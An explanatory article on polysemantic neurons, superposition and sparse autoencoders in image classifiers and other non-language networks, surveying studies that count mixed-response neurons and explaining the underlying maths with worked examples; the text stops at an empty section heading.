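# Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders in vision models and other non-language networks

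## What are polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders?

An artificial neural network computes its output through many simple units called neurons, and training on examples sets the strength of the connections between them. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to two or more unrelated kinds of input. The best-known example is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make it hard to explain a network by examining its parts one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that researchers train on the first network's internal activity to try to separate the mixed signals. The method became popular on language models. Researchers have since tried it on image classifiers, image generators, and models of proteins, genomes, sound and games, where it is less clear how well it works.

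### Neurons, layers and activation vectors

A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The neurons at one stage of the network form a layer, and the ordered list of their outputs for one input is called the activation vector. A layer of 512 neurons produces a vector of 512 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with 512 axes.

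The number of these vectors a layer produces for one input depends on the architecture. A convolutional network, the older standard design for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so each layer produces a grid of vectors, one per position. For example, a layer with a 14 by 14 grid and 512 neurons produces 196 vectors of length 512 for a single image. In this setting, "neuron" usually means the same entry in the vector at every position, also called a channel.

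A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits its input into tokens, which are fragments of words in a text and small squares in an image, and keeps one vector per token. Each layer adds to that vector the outputs of an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The running total is known as the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a channel that every component reads from and writes to. Vision transformers keep a patch token for each square of the image, and many add a class token for the whole image.

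The word "neuron" fits some of these vectors better than others. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, which sets the individual entries apart from other directions in the space. The residual stream has no such function, so one could rotate the whole space and adjust the next weights to match, changing the value of every entry without changing what the network computes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore reserve "neuron" for entries like those in an MLP, and argue that it only makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable in that case.

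### Polysemantic, monosemantic and multifaceted

A monosemantic neuron responds to only one recognisable kind of input. Barez and colleagues set a fairly strict test for a polysemantic neuron. Two distinct concepts must each produce a large activation, and changing that activation must alter the model's behaviour with respect to both. These conditions need different experiments, because the first concerns what activates the neuron and the second concerns how the network uses that activation.

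A multifaceted neuron responds to quite different pictures of one thing. For example, InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, contains neurons that respond to dog heads whether they face left or right. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced these neurons back to two mirrored pathways, one for each direction, which inhibit each other over several layers and then merge. Olah and colleagues also use "multifaceted" for polysemantic neurons, but it is more useful to keep the two apart. A network that has to distinguish a hundred breeds of dog has an obvious use for a dog-head detector that works from any side, but not for a single neuron that detects both cats and cars.

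Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends partly on the observer. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that work as one coherent unit inside a network but have no natural human description. A neuron tuned to one of these concepts would look polysemantic to any person who inspected it.

### Features as directions

If single neurons are the wrong unit, the usual replacement is the feature: a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activation vectors. A direction is a fixed recipe of neuron activities, such as "a lot of neuron 1 and a little of neuron 7". When several features are present, their directions add up:

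x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. A monosemantic neuron is the special case in which a feature's direction runs along a single axis. A feature may be a complicated function of the pixels. Elhage and colleagues stress that only the last step, from the feature strengths to the activation vector, has to be additive.

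The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent human-recognisable concepts in this way, and sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that it is true. Barez and colleagues list a fair number of counterexamples and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but far from a universal law.

Superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has neurons. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. A layer can therefore represent extra features, but with some interference. When one feature is present, others with overlapping directions seem faintly present too. Because the features outnumber the neurons, some neurons must help represent several features, which makes them polysemantic. Neurons can also be polysemantic in a layer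 that has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Suppose that activation vectors really are sums of a few directions from a long list. Recovering the list from the vectors alone is an old problem, sparse dictionary learning, which researchers worked on in the 1990s with natural images as the data and cells in the visual cortex as the comparison. An SAE is a fast, approximate way of solving it. The researcher freezes the network under study, runs a very large number of inputs through it, collects the activation vectors from one layer and trains the autoencoder on those, without any labels. It has an encoder, a decoder and a loss, the quantity that training makes small:

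- encoder: z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + c)
- decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b
- loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder subtracts an offset b from the activation vector x, takes one weighted sum for each hidden unit, adds a bias c to each sum and applies a function σ, which is ReLU in the basic version. The hidden units are called latents, and z lists their values, most of which should be zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, a column of the matrix W_dec, then adds the results and b to give the rebuilt vector x̂. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. There are normally more latents than entries in x, and the ratio of latents to entries is the expansion factor. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried expansion factors from 1 to 256 on a layer of 512 neurons, so their largest dictionary had 131,072 latents.

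The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by λ, which sets the tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count stays the same under tiny changes to the weights, so it can't guide training by small steps. Using the sum instead has two side effects. Training could lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by shrinking every latent's value and lengthening the dictionary directions to compensate. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1. The other effect, shrinkage, is harder to avoid with this loss. The penalty also reduces the values of latents that should be active, so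 a correctly identified feature comes out too weak.

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input with few active latents, and neither goal measures whether the latents are meaningful. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point to the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent per input, which could reconstruct every vector perfectly but would explain nothing. So a latent is at first only a candidate feature. To test it, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and then at what the network does when they raise its value (steering) or set it to zero (ablation).

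Reconstruction quality is also hard to judge. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, then replaced the real activations with its reconstructions. This recovered 98.2 per cent of the model's performance on the usual scale, where removing the activations entirely scores zero. Yet with the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Many latents may also be useless, because in the same study up to 90 per cent of them permanently stopped activating during training (became "dead") when the researchers took no countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7 per cent were dead in the 16-million-latent autoencoder.

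### An example with two neurons

Let a layer have two neurons, with outputs x₁ and x₂, and let it store three features. A dog in the picture gives the activation vector (1, 0), a cat gives (0, 1) and a car gives (0.71, 0.71), an arrow of length 1 halfway between the other two. Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first responds to dogs and cars and the second to cats and cars. Three latents can sort this out:

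- dog latent: ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- cat latent: ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- car latent: 3.41 · ReLU(0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂ − 0.71)

In the car latent, the expression 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂ measures how far the vector points in the car direction. A car scores 1, but a lone dog or a lone cat scores 0.71, which is the interference mentioned above. Subtracting 0.71 reduces the lone dog and cat scores to 0 and the car score to 0.29, which the factor 3.41 scales back to 1. All three latents have the form of the encoder above, with b = 0 and an expansion factor of 1.5. The table gives their rounded values.

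| In the picture | x₁ | x₂ | Dog latent | Cat latent | Car latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |

The autoencoder identifies each feature correctly when it appears alone, but it identifies a dog and a cat together as a strong car. A better encoder would not fix this. A dog and a cat together produce the vector (1, 1), which is exactly what a car of strength 1.41 would produce, so the two neurons do not carry enough information to tell the cases apart. The loss is even lower for the wrong answer, because the sparsity term is 1.41 for "car" and 2 for "dog plus cat".

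The scheme works because the features are rare. If dogs and cats appear independently, each in one picture in a hundred, the misreading occurs in one dog picture in a hundred, but if each appears in half of all pictures, it occurs in half of the dog pictures. This sparsity makes superposition workable for a network, and it also gives an autoencoder a chance of undoing it.

### Other ways of enforcing sparsity

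Because of shrinkage, most recent work replaces the penalty λ‖z‖₁ or changes how it acts. Four versions come up again and again:

- TopK autoencoders, which Gao and colleagues brought into wide use, keep the k largest latents for each vector, set the rest to zero and need no penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n vectors, so that k is only an average; on language-model activations some vectors used a single latent and others more than 80.
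- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes whatever falls below it, leaves the rest untouched and penalises the number of active latents, using an estimate to get around the missing gradient.
- Matryoshka autoencoders, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, arrange the latents in nested groups, each of which must rebuild the vector without the latents outside it, so that general features settle in the smallest group.

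The Matryoshka design addresses two faults that get worse as dictionaries grow. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a single latent, such as one for punctuation marks, with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. In feature absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent has taken them over. For example, a latent for female names might not activate on "Lily" because another latent covers that name.

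### From image classifiers to language models and back

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers studying image classifiers reported neurons that responded to unrelated things, which Olah and colleagues called a major challenge to reading a network's algorithms off its weights. Attention then moved to language models. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small artificial networks store more features than they have neurons. In the autumn of 2023, Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues both reported that sparse autoencoders found interpretable features in small language models. By June 2024, Gao and colleagues had scaled the method up to GPT-4. It then spread to other networks, including vision encoders. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) describe its use in image generators to suppress content the operator does not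 want, but they caution that the autoencoder's dictionary of features is not guaranteed to contain the concept one is looking for.

"Applying SAEs to another kind of network" can mean three different things, and they strain different parts of the method.

Some non-language networks use the same transformer architecture as language models on different data. A transformer that takes in protein sequences or images still yields one vector per token, so the sparse autoencoder method needs almost no change. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), for example, uses the same encoder and decoder equations, in the TopK version, on the output vectors of a frozen vision model. The results are harder to interpret. Most people can read ten sentences and see what the highlighted words have in common, but few can do that with ten stretches of protein. Testing is also harder. In *Evaluating the Interpretability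 of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) observe that measures such as reconstruction error transfer easily from text to images, but tests that require changing only one property of the input do not, because the attributes of a real photograph rarely vary alone. They had to construct synthetic pairs of images that differ in a single attribute, such as a bird's belly changed from plain to striped.

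Before training a sparse autoencoder on a new architecture, researchers must choose which vectors to collect. A convolutional layer produces a grid of vectors for each image. A diffusion image generator runs the same network many times as it turns noise into a picture, so every layer produces a new set of vectors at each step. Researchers must decide whether to train one dictionary on vectors from different positions and steps.

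When a network performs a new kind of task, it can be unclear what role a feature would play. A classifier outputs a label and a language model outputs the next word, so the effect of ablating a latent is fairly easy to interpret. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studies a network that builds candidate drug molecules. The autoencoder is a standard BatchTopK model that expands vectors of length 256 to 1,024 latents, with 64 active on average. But a latent in such a network might represent a chemical group or how promising a half-built molecule is, and these two possibilities would require different tests.

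Many studies depart from language models in more than one of these ways at once. A convolutional network that plays a board game differs from a language model in its data, architecture and task, so when an autoencoder does badly on it, researchers cannot tell from that result alone which difference was responsible.

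## What shows that neurons in image networks are polysemantic?

Researchers first found polysemantic neurons by examining individual neurons, and later tried to count them. The individual examples are convincing, but estimates of the share of neurons that are polysemantic range from under a fifth to about 85 per cent, mostly because the studies looked at different activations and used stricter or looser tests.

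### The cat and car neuron

Olah and colleagues report that neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. The response to car fronts makes it polysemantic, since cat faces and cat legs could be two views of the same thing.

A neuron that responds to both cats and cars may be detecting something they share, such as sleek surfaces. It would then be monosemantic, and would only seem to mix unrelated things because people describe images by the objects in them. Researchers have two main ways of checking this.

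A neuron that responds to both cats and cars might be detecting something they share, such as sleekness. One way to test this is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at those that activate the neuron most. A sleekness detector should also respond to dolphins, polished shoes and glass vases, so if only cats and cars turn up, sleekness is a poor explanation. However, a photograph contains many things at once, so this test doesn't show which of them the neuron responded to.

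In feature visualisation, a program starts from noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise a neuron's activation, so everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. But a single optimised image may show only one of the things the neuron responds to, or blend several of them unrecognisably. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, addressed this by grouping the photographs that activated the neuron most strongly and starting a separate optimisation from each group. One example was a neuron for grocery stores, which has to respond both to shopfronts and to rows of produce.

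A diversity term does a similar job without the photographs. The researcher optimises several images together and makes this quantity as large as possible:

a(x₁) + a(x₂) + … + a(xₙ) − λ · (similarity of the images to one another)

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, and λ sets how heavily to penalise resemblance. Feature visualisation of a sleekness detector should produce a range of sleek things. For the cat and car neuron, it instead produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Furry legs are not sleek, and Olah and colleagues conclude that no subtle shared feature explains the neuron. A stranger shared property is always possible, but it would have to cover furry legs and shiny car fronts while excluding most other things.

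Showing that a neuron is polysemantic is easier than showing that it isn't. InceptionV1's curve detectors passed seven tests, including synthetic curves and a copy of the detector with hand-set weights, but Olah and colleagues could not fully rule out that a rare second kind of input also activates them. Any count of monosemantic neurons may therefore be too high.

### Counting by hand

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP's image encoder comes in two designs, and they used the convolutional one, a ResNet. To survey the neurons in its last convolutional layer, they looked at images optimised to activate each neuron, the photographs that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when rendered as images.

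They sorted a sample of 50 neurons from this layer by hand and judged 76 per cent interpretable (95 per cent interval 64 to 88), 18 per cent polysemantic but with interpretable facets, and 6 per cent not interpretable so far. The 18 per cent is a rough estimate because it represents nine neurons, and a 95 per cent interval calculated the same way runs from about 7 to 29 per cent.

It also depends on a fairly broad idea of what counts as one thing. One CLIP neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, actual spiders and the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues regard neurons like this as extreme cases of multifaceted neurons, which seems right. Neurons with looser associations are harder to classify, and someone with a stricter standard might have called some of them polysemantic. For example, a Barack Obama neuron also responds to Michelle Obama, and a "morning"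 neuron responds to pictures of breakfast.

A neuron can also respond to a wider range of subjects at weaker activations. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images by hand for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump. When the activation was above 30 standard deviations, more than 90 per cent of the images were related to Trump. At weaker activations, the neuron also responded to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence.

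Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used a more systematic procedure on a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network trained to recognise scenes. For each of the 512 neurons in its final convolutional layer, they marked the image regions where the neuron's activation was in its top 0.5 per cent. They compared these regions with a dataset in which people had outlined 1,105 concepts. A search program then built a logical formula for each neuron, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", whose outlined regions best matched the marked ones. The match score was the area the two sets of regions share, divided by the area they cover together.

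Longer formulas matched the neurons better, with the average score rising from 0.059 for one concept to 0.099 for up to ten. For example, the best single label for neuron 106 was "bullring", but the longer formula showed that it detected sports fields in general. Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons alongside their formulas. They found that 69 per cent responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31 per cent were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated concepts.

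Mu and Andreas counted 31 per cent of the 128 neurons as polysemantic after inspecting images, but would have counted 53 per cent from the words of the formulas alone. For example, the regions that activated one neuron all contained vertical rails. The dataset had no label for these, and the neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which looks polysemantic. In all, 28 neurons were like this. However, a score of 0.099 is low, and the formulas leave much of what the neurons do unexplained.

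### Why the count jumps from 31 to 85 per cent

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, followed the same set-up but looked at all of a neuron's non-zero activations. They used a clustering algorithm to divide these into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and a search to find a formula of three concepts for each range. They again inspected 128 neurons, this time counting a neuron as polysemantic unless its formulas were related across all five ranges. About 85 per cent were polysemantic by this measure. Neuron 368, for instance, matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

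Part of the jump comes from requiring neurons to pass five tests instead of one. If each range had the same 31 per cent chance of failing that Mu and Andreas found in the top range, and the ranges were independent, then 0.69⁵, or about 16 per cent of neurons, would pass all five tests and 84 per cent would fail at least one. The close match is partly luck, because the ranges are surely not independent and the formulas also had to be related across ranges. But the calculation shows that the count could rise this far even if weak activations were no more mixed than strong ones.

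Weak activations are also less specific. In the lowest range, 93 per cent of neurons received what La Rosa and colleagues call default labels, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", compared with 37 per cent in the second range and close to zero in the top three. The procedure gives untrained networks the same labels, so they indicate that a neuron is not detecting anything in particular. The inspectors can't have treated every default label as an unrelated concept, because then far fewer than 15 per cent of neurons would have passed.

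Superposition is another reason to expect mixed responses at low activations, since a weak response to closets could be interference from another feature. But it would be wrong to ignore the lower ranges, because La Rosa and colleagues found that the network uses several activation ranges in its decisions.

| Study | Network | Neurons inspected | Activations examined | Judged polysemantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
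| Goh and colleagues | CLIP ResNet | 50 | Mainly the strongest | 18% |
| Mu and Andreas | ResNet-18 | 128 | Top 0.5% | 31% |
| La Rosa and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 128 | All above zero, in five ranges | About 85% |

If a polysemantic neuron is one that responds *strongly* to unrelated things, the 31 per cent figure is the better estimate. The 85 per cent figure comes closer to measuring how often a single description doesn't cover everything a neuron responds to. La Rosa and colleagues call their evaluation subjective and offer the number only as an indication. *PURE* (2024), a study of ResNet-50, reports a few hundred clearly polysemantic neurons out of 2,048, which is nearer the lower figure.

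### What CLIP neurons do to the output

These counts are based on what activates a neuron. The stricter definition from Barez and colleagues also requires the neuron to affect the model's behaviour with respect to both concepts. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) studied neurons' effects on behaviour, using the version of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer.

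The two usual ways of measuring a neuron's effect work badly in CLIP's image encoder. A neuron's direct contribution to the output is negligible, and removing the neuron changes little because others make up for the loss. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore calculated what each neuron adds to the output through attention in later layers, which they call its second-order effect. Each neuron's second-order effect was large on fewer than 2 per cent of images. It also pointed in nearly the same direction each time, so replacing it with a single fixed direction, scaled for each image, hardly reduced the model's accuracy.

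CLIP places images and texts in one shared space, so a weighted sum of text directions can approximate a neuron's direction. For neuron 2914 in layer 9, the top words included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effects showed both cars and boats. So when this neuron is active, it moves CLIP's representation of the image towards both cars and boats.

This example is less clear-cut than the cat and car neuron. When Gandelsman and colleagues used whole phrases instead of single words, the list for the same neuron included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and a celebrity endorsing a brand. Those three could all fit a single concept, luxury, although the list also included the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. The method describes any direction as a mixture of texts, so a mixed list is weak evidence of polysemanticity by itself.

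A better test is whether the mixtures can fool the model. Gandelsman and colleagues picked neurons that help CLIP choose between two classes, collected the words those neurons mix together, and had an image generator make pictures containing the things those words name. CLIP classified an average of 22.7 out of 100 such dog pictures as deer. The average was 0.3 with words from random neurons and 3.3 with the words that CLIP's text encoder places closest to the difference between the two classes. For the other four pairs of classes, the attack succeeded with between 5.3 and 8.0 pictures out of 100. The overlaps therefore influence the output, but the attack usually fails.

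### Automatic scores

A layer can have thousands of neurons, so several groups have tried to automate the work of human inspectors. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) score a neuron by how similar its five most activating images are to one another. They measure similarity with a second network trained for image classification.

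Klindt and colleagues checked their similarity measure against an experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues (2023). People saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that barely do, then guessed which of two new images also activates it strongly. For comparison, a program used the similarity measure to choose the new image most similar to the nine strongly activating ones. The program predicted people's choices moderately well in the early layers of a ResNet-50, with a score of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did less well in later layers, where the best-known polysemantic neurons are, so Klindt and colleagues did the rest of their analysis in an early layer.

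One study compared the 256 neurons with 256 directions found by grouping similar activation vectors. The directions scored higher than the neurons, as expected if features are spread across several neurons. But the same gap appeared in untrained networks. Similar images tend to produce similar activation vectors even when the weights are random, so some of the advantage probably comes from the grouping itself rather than from what the network has learned.

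Klindt and colleagues repeated the comparison on three sets of brain data: recordings from 449 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognising objects; recordings from 159 neurons in a macaque face area; and brain scans of eight people. In all three, the directions were easier to interpret than the single units. This fits neuroscientists' earlier reports of neurons with "mixed selectivity", their term for much the same thing as polysemanticity. However, the result for untrained networks weakens the inference here too. The brain scans are weaker evidence still, because each unit in a scan pools the activity of many neurons and would look mixed even if the individual neurons were not.

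Factors other than polysemanticity, such as cluttered backgrounds, can lower the similarity among the top images. Two measures from 2025 therefore look for separate clusters among the images.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, take the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most, convert them into vectors with CLIP and sort them into two to five clusters. Their polysemanticity index multiplies three numbers:

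PSI = Ŝ · Q̂ · D̂

S measures how well separated the clusters are, Q how closely they follow the dataset's class labels, and D how clearly a text can name each cluster. The hats mean that Gupta and Kumar compare each number with chance, so a neuron at chance level gets 0.5 on each and 0.125 overall. In a ResNet-50, neurons in the last group of layers scored well above those in the group before it.

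The index has serious problems. To find the chance level for S, Gupta and Kumar rotate all the vectors together. S depends only on the distances between vectors, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so this comparison can't show whether the clusters are better than chance. D is the gap between the best and second-best text for each cluster, and doesn't compare the clusters with each other. A neuron that responds to two breeds of dog could therefore score highly, although it is merely multifaceted. D also depends heavily on the text encoder, and the scores from two encoders had a correlation of only 0.21.

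Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring neurons by swapping patches in the images. A patch from the same cluster as the original raised the neuron's activation, while a patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. They take this as confirmation that the clusters are real, but the drop is odd, because a polysemantic neuron should respond strongly to both. Perhaps the new patch did not fit the rest of the image.

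Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a simpler formula that does compare the clusters. SemanticLens crops the top images to the part that mattered for the neuron, converts the crops into vectors with a model such as CLIP, and splits them into two clusters. If s₁ and s₂ are the sums of the vectors in each cluster, then

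polysemanticity = 1 − cos(s₁, s₂)

The cosine is 1 when the two sums point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A neuron with two very different clusters has a cosine close to 0, which gives it a score close to 1. A separate "clarity" score is the average similarity between all pairs of crops.

Dreyer and colleagues compared their measures with judgements from more than 200 online participants and found correlations above 0.74. They also found that polysemanticity was higher in the narrow ResNet-18, which has fewer neurons to divide its features among. Training a network with a penalty on its activations, much like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder, made its neurons less polysemantic. The last two results are roughly what superposition would predict.

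### Are vision transformers more polysemantic?

Dreyer and colleagues report lower clarity in vision transformers than in ResNets. They suggest this is because vision transformers often use activation functions other than ReLU, which make it easier to superimpose signals. In ResNets, which use ReLU, a high activation tends to go with one specific pattern.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Its method of cropping images was not available for vision transformers, so it used a rougher one that leaves in more background, which could lower clarity. It also used the vectors just before the final classification. In a standard vision transformer, that vector comes from the residual stream, whose individual entries have no special status, whereas in a ResNet it consists of neurons that have passed through ReLU. The transformer might have looked better if the neurons inside its MLPs had been examined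 instead.

Other evidence doesn't settle whether vision transformers and convolutional networks differ in polysemanticity. *VisionLogic* (2025) describes visual concepts through predicates, each tied to one unit of the network. In its examples, a vision transformer tends to involve more predicates per concept than a ResNet. This indicates that a concept is spread over several units, which is different from one unit having several meanings. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found that both designs progress from abstract patterns in early layers to concrete objects in late ones, but did not compare their polysemanticity.

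Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, tried to describe the effect of each neuron in CLIP's ResNet with a single direction, as Gandelsman and colleagues had done for the transformer. This time accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell from 70.7 to 66.9 per cent. With four directions per neuron, it was 70.0 per cent. The ResNet neurons therefore have more varied effects than the transformer's. But the number of directions does not measure polysemanticity, because a neuron with a single direction can still be polysemantic, as the one for yachts and cabriolets may be.

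The claim that vision transformers are more polysemantic is plausible, but it depends mainly on one comparison that treated the two designs differently. A hand count of MLP neurons in a vision transformer, using Goh and colleagues' method, would be more informative.

### Who decides what is unrelated?

Every figure above depends on someone or something judging whether two inputs are related. A judge who knew only the names of objects would have wrongly called the vertical rails neuron polysemantic. Judges can also miss polysemanticity. Dreyer and colleagues point out that an image encoder may represent the stripes of a zebra and those of a striped fish similarly, although a network that has to tell the two animals apart could treat them very differently.

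Klindt and colleagues and Dreyer and colleagues compared the measures with human judgements, but this answers only part of the objection. It shows that a program can stand in for people, at least in some layers, but not that people group images the way the network does. Trying several encoders helps a little more, because a neuron that looks polysemantic with all of them is less likely to reflect the quirks of one. Dreyer and colleagues found, encouragingly, that newer and better CLIP models matched human judgements more closely, but the correlation between Gupta and Kumar's two encoders was only 0.21.

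The objection weakens the percentages much more than the evidence that polysemantic neurons exist. A different judge could easily arrive at 20 or 50 per cent instead of 31, but a reasonable judge is unlikely to call furry legs and car bumpers the same thing. Researchers can also find evidence without comparing top images, by following the weights that lead into a neuron. In InceptionV1, weights lead from a clean car detector into neurons that mainly detect dogs.

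## Why does one neuron respond to unrelated things?

The most common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which would justify giving a sparse autoencoder more latents than the layer has neurons. But if neurons become polysemantic for some other reason, a simpler method might separate the signals just as well.

### The car circuit

Olah and colleagues found a neuron in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 that detects cars from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal goes to several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than to another clean car detector.

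Olah and colleagues interpret the mixing of cars and dogs as a way to store both features in shared neurons. The network had already isolated cars in layer mixed4c and only mixed them with dogs afterwards, so the mixing probably doesn't happen because recognising the two depends on the same intermediate steps. Olah and colleagues suggest that sharing frees neurons for more important tasks, and that later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

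A later layer can tell these unrelated things apart by combining several neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A car neuron in the next layer can add their activations and respond only when the sum passes a threshold that neither reaches alone, so a car wheel activates it but a cat ear or a dumbbell doesn't.

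The circuit is good evidence that this mixture did not come from entangled computation, but it doesn't show that the layer was short of neurons, which is the central claim of the superposition account.

### Why rare features can share neurons

Elhage and colleagues tested whether a shortage of neurons would lead to sharing in a very small network. They made up lists of feature strengths x, in which each feature was absent with a fixed probability and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. The network had to compress each list into fewer numbers h and then rebuild it:

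- compress: h = Wx
- rebuild: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and training reduced the squared error, with more weight on the more important features. With five features and only two numbers to store them in, the result depended on how rare the features were:

- When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three.
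- When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions.
- When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an even smaller case to show why rarity matters. Two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. The network recovers the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. If each is present with probability p, independently of the other, the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always treating the other as absent gives an error of p. Sharing therefore reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002 when each feature is present in one input in a hundred, but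 makes no difference when each is present half the time.

The pentagon works similarly. When only one feature is active, it also produces a signal of about 0.31 times its strength for each of its two neighbours, which a negative bias can remove. The signal for the two features on the far side is negative, so ReLU removes it. Without ReLU, the network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

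These experiments show that training can produce superposition, but under conditions that favor it. The researchers chose the features and made them rare, and the network only had to store them. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

### Which features share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the available dimensions as a budget. The share that feature i receives is its capacity:

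Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the feature's direction, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature whose direction is at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. Each feature has a capacity of 0.5 in an opposite pair and 0.4 in the pentagon. The pentagon's five capacities add up to 2, which is the number of dimensions and the largest possible total.

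To reduce its loss as much as possible, a network should give its limited capacity to whichever feature would reduce the loss most, until that feature has a full dimension or another feature would benefit more. In the model that Scherlis and colleagues solved exactly, the most important features each get a full dimension, moderately important features share dimensions, and the least important features get no capacity.

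The size of the middle group depends on kurtosis, k, which is high when a feature is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. Rare features have high kurtosis. If k is 3 (the value for a normal distribution) or less, no features share. Above that, a feature shares if its importance v satisfies

2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ

where λ is a cutoff that depends on the number of dimensions and the competing features. For a feature present in one input in a hundred, k is about 98, so features share if their importance is between roughly a fiftieth of the cutoff and the cutoff itself.

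This could explain why InceptionV1 contains both clean curve detectors and a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, if curves matter more to the classifier. However, capacity only measures how much features overlap. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves every capacity unchanged, so a feature with a capacity of 1 could still be spread across many neurons.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

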